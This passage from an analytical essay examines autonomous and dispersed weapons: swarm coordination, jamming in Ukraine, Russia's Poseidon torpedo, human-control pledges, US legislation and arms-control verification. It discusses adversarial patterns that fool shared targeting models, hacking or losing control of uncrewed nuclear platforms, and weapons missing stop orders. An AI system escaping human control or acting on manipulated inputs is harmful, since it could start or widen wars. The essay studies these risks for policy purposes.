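| Central | One planner collects all the data and gives each drone a target | Fast links between the planner and every drone | Yes, the planner |
| Hierarchical | A planner gives each squad leader an area, and the leader assigns targets within it | Links within squads and up to the planner | Only partly, if squads can continue without the planner |
| By consensus | The drones vote, or bid for each target so that the best-placed one gets it | Modest links between drones | No |
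| Emergent | Each drone follows its own rules and reacts to what it sees the others do | No direct links | No |

Birds flock through emergent coordination. Animals can also coordinate through changes they make to their surroundings, as termites do when they build a mound. Biologists call this stigmergy. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, discusses pairing such cues with responses a force has chosen in advance for specific situations.

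Only emergent coordination disperses control to individual drones. In a consensus swarm, no drone is in charge, but none can commit the group without the others' agreement. A hierarchical swarm is dispersed only if its squad leaders may open fire without the planner's approval.

These forms of coordination also do not determine who may authorize the use of force. Fifty drones could arrange themselves like a flock of starlings and still wait for one officer to approve every shot. Scharre suggests mixed arrangements in which drones handle tactics among themselves while people decide on strategy, or one person sets goals while another approves attacks. He thinks the best swarm would use a central planner while its communication links worked and decide locally when they failed. An enemy could then force the swarm out of central control by jamming those links, perhaps when its owner badly wanted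 to keep it under control.

### How dispersal can steady a crisis

Dispersal protects against decapitation because no single building or person is essential. An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation must find and disable most of the units, which makes a surprise attack harder to plan and less likely to succeed. Scharre adds that an enemy might capture or mislead some members of a decentralised swarm but could not take over the whole swarm through one controller.

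He compares such a swarm with the paratroopers who landed in Normandy in 1944. The airdrop scattered them so badly that it wrecked the Allied plan, but the Germans then faced small groups of soldiers around and behind their positions. The paratroopers could continue because they understood the aim and didn't need detailed orders. They were also trained people with a shared picture of the war, so the comparison is better evidence that dispersal is valuable than that machines would use it as well.

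Confidence that retaliation will follow also reduces the pressure to fire early, as Yarynich argued about Perimeter. Eisenhower's instructions could have had this effect even though they were secret, because the president knew about them and was the one deciding whether to wait. But this benefit depends on the units surviving. Giving a missile field commander permission to fire doesn't protect missiles that an enemy can destroy in their silos, and it may give the commander a reason to fire early.

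Dispersed machines can also keep operating when nobody can contact them, and Altmann and Sauer point out that radio silence makes them harder to detect. Radio jamming cannot disrupt a drone flock whose members coordinate by watching one another, though smoke or darkness might.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how jamming can move part of a decision into the weapon. A small attack drone usually sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is about 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the pilot most needs it.

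Both sides have responded by adding small computers that follow the pilot's chosen target in the camera image and finish the attack. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these guidance kits by the end of the year. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the software has control only briefly, after a person has chosen the target.

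An army can also counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both sides fly drones that a pilot controls through a thin optical fibre, which unrolls behind the drone. Radio jammers can't interrupt the fibre, but the spool limits the drone's range and the fibre can snag or break.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bombers at several air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes with onboard software. Some of the bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, so a tactical weapon with a little autonomy had reached a strategic target. But people had spent more than a year preparing the raid and chose its targets and timing. The drones did not detect an attack on Ukraine and retaliate for it. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that jamming encourages armies to automate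 the end of an attack, but very weak evidence that a government would let separate nuclear units decide to retaliate.

### Local views and group behaviour

In a dispersed force, fighting can start wherever a unit has authority to fire, and each unit sees only its own surroundings. A drone boat may detect a foreign patrol vessel approaching fast, while headquarters knows that the vessel is answering a distress call. A similar problem arose during the Cuban missile crisis, when the US Air Force test-fired a long-range missile. A Soviet commander with authority to fire and no news from Moscow might have mistaken the test for an attack.

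Machines can misread events faster than people can. Altmann and Sauer fear that when two swarms meet, a sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden movement by the other side, could set off an attack. A swarm might also react to its own members. Suppose each drone is programmed to shoot at anything its own sensors classify as hostile and to help any neighbour that is shooting. If one drone misclassifies a fishing boat as hostile, its neighbours join in, and then their neighbours do too. Every drone has followed its rules, even though only the first may have had any evidence of a threat.

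An engineer who tested one drone at a time would never see this happen. Testing the whole group is better, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the group's size. If each of 50 drones can be patrolling, chasing or shooting, the group has 3 to the power of 50 possible combinations, or about 700 billion trillion, without counting differences in the weather or the enemy's actions. Engineers can simulate a large sample of these and look for dangerous patterns, but they can only guess at the rules of a rival's swarm, which would add many more combinations. Even two simple programs can surprise their owners. Altmann and Sauer recall that in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million.

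Responsibility also becomes unclear. When Soviet officers shot down the American U-2 over Cuba in 1962, Moscow could tell them they had acted too hastily, and they could change their behaviour. Nobody can court-martial a drone, as Altmann and Sauer note, and the programmer, the manufacturer and the officer who launched it may blame one another. More urgently, the victim's government has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Its rival could truthfully report a malfunction, but a government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to claim the same.

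### Hearing a ceasefire

Japan surrendered in 1945, but Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974. He had seen leaflets announcing that the war was over but thought they were an enemy trick. He stopped only when his former commanding officer travelled to the island and cancelled his orders.

An autonomous unit could also have trouble recognizing a real ceasefire. If it accepts any message telling it to stop, an enemy can stop it with a forged one. If it requires a valid code, a real ceasefire order may fail because the code has changed or the people who knew it are dead. If the unit stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it by jamming its communications. If it keeps fighting, the jamming may block a ceasefire order that the enemy wants it to receive.

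A single order is unlikely to stop every unit in a large force. As an illustration, suppose a government orders 200 drones to stop, and each has an independent 98% chance of receiving the order. On average, four drones will miss it, and the chance that all 200 receive it is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2%. A second broadcast an hour later would reach some of the drones that missed the first, but by then one of them might have sunk a ship whose crew believed the fighting was over.

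The American instructions of 1959 relied on crews to deal with part of this problem. The Atlantic commander was to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A bomber crew warned in this way would listen for a recall and might look for other signs that the war had ended, whereas a machine checks only the channels its designers gave it.

### One program in many machines

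Dispersed units may still all make the same mistake. If a navy installs one learned model in every drone, they will all share any flaw in the model. Destroying headquarters won't disable such a force, but an enemy who finds a flaw might be able to disable it by exploiting that flaw.

Suppose five drones vote on whether a ship is hostile, and each is wrong about one difficult case in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong together is

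10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If five drones each judge a ship wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 12 times less often than a single drone. The vote loses this advantage if the drones run the same software and see the ship from almost the same angle, so that they always make the same errors. It is then wrong 10% of the time. If half of each drone's errors come from the shared software and half from its own sensors, the vote is wrong about 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why five agreeing machines may provide little more evidence than one.

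An enemy can exploit this. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially designed inputs could make neural networks misidentify objects with high confidence, and that nobody had a full remedy. A painted pattern that makes one drone mistake a hospital ship for a destroyer would probably work on any other drone running the same model. The drones' separate positions help a little, because a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another.

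Human commanders can also share faulty instructions. Under the original Furtherance orders, commanders thousands of kilometres apart could all have attacked China over something the Soviet Union had done, although a commander might have seen that this made no sense and disobeyed. Common software has the advantage that its owner can correct every copy with a single update, much as Johnson corrected the orders in 1968. But an update is also a hidden form of central control. It could spread a new fault to the whole force, and units out of radio contact would keep running the old version.

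Buying different models from different manufacturers would cost more, and the models might still share weaknesses if their makers trained them on the same images.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, would carry a nuclear weapon a very long way from anyone who could control it. Gazzetta's *Το υποβρύχιο-εφιάλτης της Ρωσίας* gives its length as almost 25 metres. The article puts most estimates of its explosive power at 2 to 10 megatons but mentions claims as high as 100, a range that shows how little outsiders know. Putin has claimed a successful test launch.

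Russia's new submarine *Khabarovsk*, designed to carry the Poseidon torpedo, was on sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026 (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). It can hold up to six Poseidons, which have a range of about 10,000 kilometres, according to a Military Watch Magazine article relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti (Белкин, 2026, *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море*). Vesti also mentioned recent remarks by Putin that work on the weapon would soon be finished, so it was apparently not yet complete.

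No public evidence shows that Poseidon can detect an attack and launch itself. "Autonomous" seems to mean that it navigates on its own after people have decided to launch it. On that reading, it is an uncrewed delivery vehicle. It would become part of an automated response system only if Russia connected its launch to something like Perimeter, or left it waiting at sea with instructions to attack under certain conditions.

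The case for Poseidon is that it secures retaliation. El Español's *Así avanza el submarino Khabarovsk, diseñado para los torpedos nucleares Poseidón* (2026) explains that even if missile defences stopped part of Russia's ballistic arsenal, a torpedo could still arrive underwater, where it would be hard to find and harder to stop. If this made Russian leaders more confident that they could retaliate, they would have less reason to launch on warning. Horowitz and colleagues list stronger second-strike forces and control by a few trusted people among the reasons a state might want uncrewed nuclear platforms.

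Several facts weaken this case. Russia already has missile submarines, and no existing defence could stop a large attack by its ballistic missiles. El Español notes that Poseidon is extremely expensive and still has technical unknowns. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν*, relaying a Telegraph report, adds that sonar might detect it. Russia planned to have 30 torpedoes and four new submarines, besides the converted *Belgorod*. The torpedoes are dispersed only after launch. Until then, up to six travel in one crewed submarine, so sinking it would destroy them all.

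Once Poseidon is launched, control is the main concern. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an enemy might hack an uncrewed nuclear platform, or that its owner might lose control of it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a speed chosen for illustration, a journey of 10,000 kilometres would take more than four days. A war could end in that time, and Poseidon, unlike a bomber, has no crew who could ask whether the order still made sense. Very low frequency radio, which navies use to reach submarines, penetrates only a few tens of metres of seawater, while Newsit says Poseidon can dive to about 1,000 metres. To receive a recall order at that depth, it would have to rise, trail an antenna or pick up a sound signal, and any of these could make it easier to find. Russia has not said publicly whether it can recall a Poseidon after launch.

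William Alberque, a former NATO official quoted by Newsit, suggests that Russia could exploit this danger. At the start of a crisis, it might launch a Poseidon torpedo, announce the launch, and threaten to hit American submarine bases if the United States came to its allies' aid. Russia would then be acting like Schelling's climber moving towards the edge. But Washington would have a reason to back down only if Russia could still stop the torpedo, which is harder if it is deep enough to avoid detection.

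## Mixed arrangements, brakes and agreements

A force under central control is easier to stop but easier to disable. Dispersed units are harder to destroy, but any of them may start shooting on its own. Designers can combine the two, and an example with invented numbers shows what a combination might gain and what could make it fail.

### Fifty units in a crisis

Suppose a country has 50 armed units, and each has a 0.1% chance of firing because of a false trigger during a crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that none fires is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95.1%, so at least one unit fires by mistake in about 4.9% of crises. If one centre with the same error rate decides for all of them, mistakes happen in only 0.1% of crises, but all 50 units fire each time. The average number of units that fire by mistake is 0.05 per crisis in both cases.

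The safer arrangement depends on how much harm a single shot does. If the units carry nuclear weapons, one mistaken launch may start a war, and the dispersed force makes that mistake about 49 times as often as the central one. If the units are small drones, a government might apologise for one sunken patrol boat and pay compensation. But 50 sunken boats would look like a deliberate attack, so the central force's mistakes could be more dangerous even though they are rarer.

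The dispersed force is more likely to be able to retaliate after an enemy attack. If the centre has a 50% chance of surviving, the central force can retaliate in about half of cases. The dispersed force can retaliate unless the enemy destroys all 50 units. If each unit has a 20% chance of surviving, the chance that all are destroyed is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about one in 70,000. This higher chance of retaliation may not add much deterrence, because a 50% chance is already about ten times what is needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example, who would gain 1 and lose 20.

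Now suppose that a unit may fire only if a second unit has also detected an attack. The chance that at least two of the 50 make a mistake in the same crisis is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12%

This is almost as low as the figure for the centre, and usually only two units fire. At least two units survive 99.98% of attacks, so retaliation is still nearly certain. But the rule has to limit firing to the units that agree. If any two could release all 50, an average of about 0.06 units would fire by mistake per crisis, slightly more than with no rule.

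| Arrangement | Crises with false firing | Units that usually fire by mistake | Average firing by mistake per crisis | Some retaliation after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty units, each acting alone | 4.9% | 1 | 0.05 | Over 99.9% |
| One centre | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Two units must agree, independent errors | 0.12% | 2 | 0.002 | Over 99.9% |
| Two units must agree, identical errors | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | Over 99.9% |
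| Two units must agree, all links jammed | 0% | None | 0 | 0% |

Shared software can remove most of the benefit. If all 50 units run the same learned model and make the same mistakes, a second unit will always confirm the first one's error. False firing is then no more frequent than with independent errors, but 50 units fire instead of two. Requiring more units to agree doesn't help. A three-unit rule would reduce false firing to about one crisis in 53,000 if errors were independent, but the rate would stay at one in 1,000 if they were identical.

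The shared model could also fail to recognise a real attack. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy knows how to hide an attack from it, the chance of retaliation falls to about 90%, however many units survive.

Jamming causes a different problem, because units have to communicate to agree. On average, ten units survive an attack. If jamming leaves each survivor with a 50% chance of being able to exchange messages, the chance of an agreed retaliation is still about 97%, but it falls to about 26% if each has only a 10% chance. Designers could let isolated units fire alone, which would bring the chance of retaliation back above 99.9%. But the chance of false firing would then return to 4.9% in any crisis where the links failed, so an enemy could remove the safeguard by jamming them.

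### Dividing and limiting authority

Designers can also divide authority between leaders and units, or put limits on what a unit may do.

| Arrangement | Credibility of the threat | Survival of the ability to retaliate | Escalation | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central permission, local execution | Close to that of an ordinary human threat | Lost if leaders die before giving permission | No unit can start a war alone, but strikes may continue after conditions change | The owner's officials, from records of orders |
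| Local defence, central control of retaliation | Better denial, with the same threat of punishment | Better if the defences protect leaders and weapons | Most mistakes stay small | Rivals can see some of the weapons, but not their settings |
| Authority that expires | Weaker as the deadline approaches | Lost if the permission runs out first | Units that miss a ceasefire eventually stop | Rivals, but only after the deadline |
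| Limits of area and force | A smaller threat, but easier to believe | Little change | Each mistake has a maximum size | Rivals can watch positions and count some weapons |
| Built-in delay | Little change if the force can survive an attack | Worse for vulnerable weapons | People have time to discover a false alarm | Inspectors, if the delay is physical |
| Stop order | Weaker, because leaders may cancel | Open to forged orders | Fighting can end quickly if units receive the order | Rivals can watch a demonstration |

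In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, describes a possible form of central permission with local execution. A president approves one war option, and autonomous weapons already in the region attack their assigned targets without further approval. Vaddi adds that no American nuclear delivery system works this way, though people might see benefits in it in 30 years. Requiring the president's approval keeps a single drone from starting the war, but that approval can quickly become outdated. If the enemy offers a truce an hour later, the weapons will still be attacking their targets.

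Local defence can be combined with central control of retaliation, so that who decides depends on the time available. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its defences can fire automatically, while leaders usually have longer to decide whether to strike back. In the example, 50 automatic defences would fire by mistake in 4.9% of crises. Most of these mistakes would only waste an interceptor, but some could be as serious as the Patriot shootdowns. A mistaken strike on the enemy would happen in only 0.1% of crises. Rivals may struggle to recognise this arrangement, because the launch tubes on many American warships can hold either interceptors or cruise missiles.

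Authority that expires helps with ceasefires, because a drone that misses the order to stop will still stop when its authority runs out, perhaps six hours later. But an enemy that kills the leaders can try to avoid the drones until then. A longer period preserves more of the deterrent but lets a stray drone fight on for longer. Authority that lasts until contact returns, as in Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, doesn't run out if the leaders are dead, but a commander may wrongly conclude that nobody is left to call.

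Limits on force can stop a series of replies from growing. In the earlier model, where each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last, a cap at ten times the first action would take effect at the thirteenth reply, and the exchange would stay at that level until someone intervened. Limits on where weapons may operate can keep them away from especially dangerous targets. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, so designers could bar the weapons from the area around it. However, an enemy who knows where the weapons may operate can shoot from just outside that area.

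Physical limits are more dependable than limits in software. A drone that carries two missiles cannot fire a third, whatever its program does.

A built-in delay gives people time to cancel a response, much as the five-second pause gave traders time to reconsider during the flash crash. Suppose people would discover nine out of ten false triggers within half an hour. A half-hour delay would reduce false firing from 4.9% to 0.5% of crises for the separate units, and from 0.1% to 0.01% for the centre. It would not reduce retaliation by units that had already survived the attack. But missiles in silos might be destroyed before the delay ended, and automatic missile defences usually can't wait at all.

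A stop order weakens the kind of commitment in Schelling's steering-wheel example, but his "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on having a stop order. Designers can also make a weapon harder to start than to stop, for example by requiring two officials to approve firing but letting either one halt it. This makes sense for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could be much worse than a late one. It makes less sense for a ship under missile attack, where a mistaken order to stop could kill the crew.

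The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Engineers would have to specify those actions in advance. That is fairly easy for a nuclear launch order but harder for a conventional attack on a satellite, which one side might see as routine and the other as preparation for a nuclear strike.

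### Pledges on human control

Governments have made more promises about nuclear launch decisions than about any of the other limits. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States rule out using AI this way. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials thought this was weird and wondered why anyone would do that. In his account, the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had bigger matters to deal with. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

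The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The pledge therefore covers people who interpret warnings and people who carry out orders, but it doesn't exclude AI from their work. McGuire calls the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command systems "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to greatly improve early warning. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The pledge doesn't specify how much an officer must know or how long they must have to think, so an officer who approved whatever a screen recommended might still satisfy it.

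In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, and Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration* describes the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries. Vaddi does not call it an agreement, as people often do, but he told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts was a success because it showed that they had the same intent.

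The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the American pledge because it covers only the decision. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand, the president would choose the responses in advance, so a government could argue that a human had made the decision and that the system complied with the Biden–Xi statement. It would be much harder to argue that the system complied with the American pledge, because no person would be in the loop when the machine assessed the attack and carried out the decision.

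Russia has made no comparable public commitment. McGuire thinks Russia automated retaliation because its leaders did not trust their people to use the weapons and its military was less professional than the American one. He sees little benefit in the United States doing the same, since its presidents can expect their orders to be obeyed and its planners have prepared extensively for a decapitation strike. Horowitz similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries less sure of their second-strike capability may refuse to promise human control. The countries most willing to promise human control may therefore be those with the least reason to automate.

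The wording is even less settled for conventional weapons. In The Cove's comparison of standards, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in September 2025. A ship whose crew has ten seconds to veto a shot might meet some of these standards and fail others, depending on who interprets them.

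### American law and policy

Congress has already put a version of human control into law, in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, an annual law that sets defence policy. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's statement that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this could apply to officers below the president. If a president delegated a decision to a regional commander, for example, that commander would also have to be in the loop. But section 1638 states a policy and does not make automated launch a crime.

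In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 that would go further, prohibiting AI or autonomous systems from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would also require safeguards for autonomous weapons in general. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

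These records would be useful because an operator can't learn when to stop a weapon without knowing how it tends to fail. Records of near misses are especially valuable, since near misses are usually more common than accidents and do less harm. Testing also matters, but Liang reports that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so the remaining testers could have more weapons to check.

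The draft would not ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A program could therefore recommend which cities or missile bases to attack, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

None of these proposed rules had become law by mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the act's future as uncertain, with Congress divided over defence spending and Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and defence spending together. There may be some common ground on safeguards, since the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also includes an AI incident-reporting programme and an update to policy on autonomous systems.

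The Pentagon can also set limits through Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* explains that the original 2012 version was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by coding errors, communication problems and cyberattacks. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the revision that President Trump ordered in June was due by early September 2026. A directive is quicker to change than a law. This helps when technology changes, but it also lets a later defence secretary remove a safeguard without asking Congress.

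Companies that supply AI have tried to set limits too. Liang's article in Arms Control Today also reports that Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the article calls "unprecedented coercive actions". McGuire says Anthropic had not opposed all fully autonomous weapons but thought the technology wasn't ready. A supplier's refusal can restrict how a military uses that supplier's model, but the military may be able to buy another.

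The Pentagon is preparing to field more autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president could create the planned Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law, although some of its budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. Vincent quotes a memo in which the project's leaders wrote that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The new command could therefore begin work before Congress decides on the Senate's safeguards.

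### Agreements between rivals

National rules can reduce a country's own mistakes, but they do little to help a rival understand those mistakes. Since 2023, the United States has promoted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary set of principles. Horowitz reports that 60 countries have endorsed it, and considers it a start towards shared norms and an example of a confidence-building measure. Rivals use such measures to make accidental war less likely, for example by sharing information, allowing observers, setting rules for encounters or limiting military operations.

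He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between the two navies, though Horowitz thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. A new agreement could encourage countries to tell each other about autonomous systems they have deployed and to report accidents quickly. It could also fill some of the gaps Shugart found in how existing US–China agreements cover uncrewed craft.

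Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat rams a Philippine ship because of a software fault. If Beijing explained this within minutes, Manila might wait before responding. But Beijing could give the same explanation if it had ordered the collision. The explanation would be more believable if China had reported earlier faults even when nobody else had noticed them, and if it kept similar boats in port while engineers investigated. China would then have less reason to lie, since a false report would mean losing the use of those boats for a time.

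Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. During a war, a government might not want to reveal where its drones are or admit that they have a fault that an enemy could exploit. Sharing too much could also help a rival build more reliable weapons. He suggests that sharing safety technology might be easier, as long as the technology does not improve military capabilities. His model is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without the right code, but he does not yet know what the equivalent for AI would be.

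### Checking compliance

Inspectors could count missiles much more easily than they could check who controls them, because the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that this kind of problem makes meaningful verification almost impossible. Their argument, which concerns AI in general, is that the same model can draft a legal document in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". According to a note at the end of the article, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it.

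Dodge and Hochberg also expect unequal compliance. They think the rule of law would make the United States largely obey an agreement, while members of China's ruling party would make sure that China did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. Other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to respond, so better inspections alone would not have solved the problem. Instead of an agreement, Dodge and Hochberg would restrict rivals' access to advanced chips and other technology while the United States develops AI as quickly as possible.

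This argument is strongest against limits on AI research or on autonomous conventional weapons. A country that secretly removed human approval from its drones might gain an immediate advantage in battle, and its rival might discover the violation only after losing ships. The argument is weaker for nuclear launch decisions, because secretly automating retaliation would not add to deterrence if enemies did not know about it. A country might still do so to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, but the benefit would have to outweigh the danger of a mistaken launch.

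Unequal compliance would also disadvantage the United States less in this case. If McGuire is right that the United States gains little from removing people from the initial launch decision, it would probably keep them there whatever Russia or China did. An unverified promise would then be easy to keep but would change little about American behaviour. It would mainly help by giving officials a standard to defend if a future leader wanted to automate the decision, and a starting point for discussing warning systems and launch procedures.

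Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is also risky, because Horowitz's theory predicts that China or Russia would be more willing to accept the dangers of automation if American advances made them doubt that their nuclear forces could survive an attack. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that these countries will pursue their political goals anyway, so American restraint would weaken the United States without making either country more cautious. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals automate mainly from fear or from ambition, and there is little public evidence about their nuclear decisions to settle it.

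Some limits would be easier to verify because they are physical. If two countries agreed to store certain warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could visit the storage sites, and satellites might detect trucks moving the warheads back. The distance would create a delay that changing the software could not remove. But a country that feared a surprise attack might not accept the delay, and inspectors would need access to very sensitive sites. The United States and Russia would also start from a weaker position than before, because New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.
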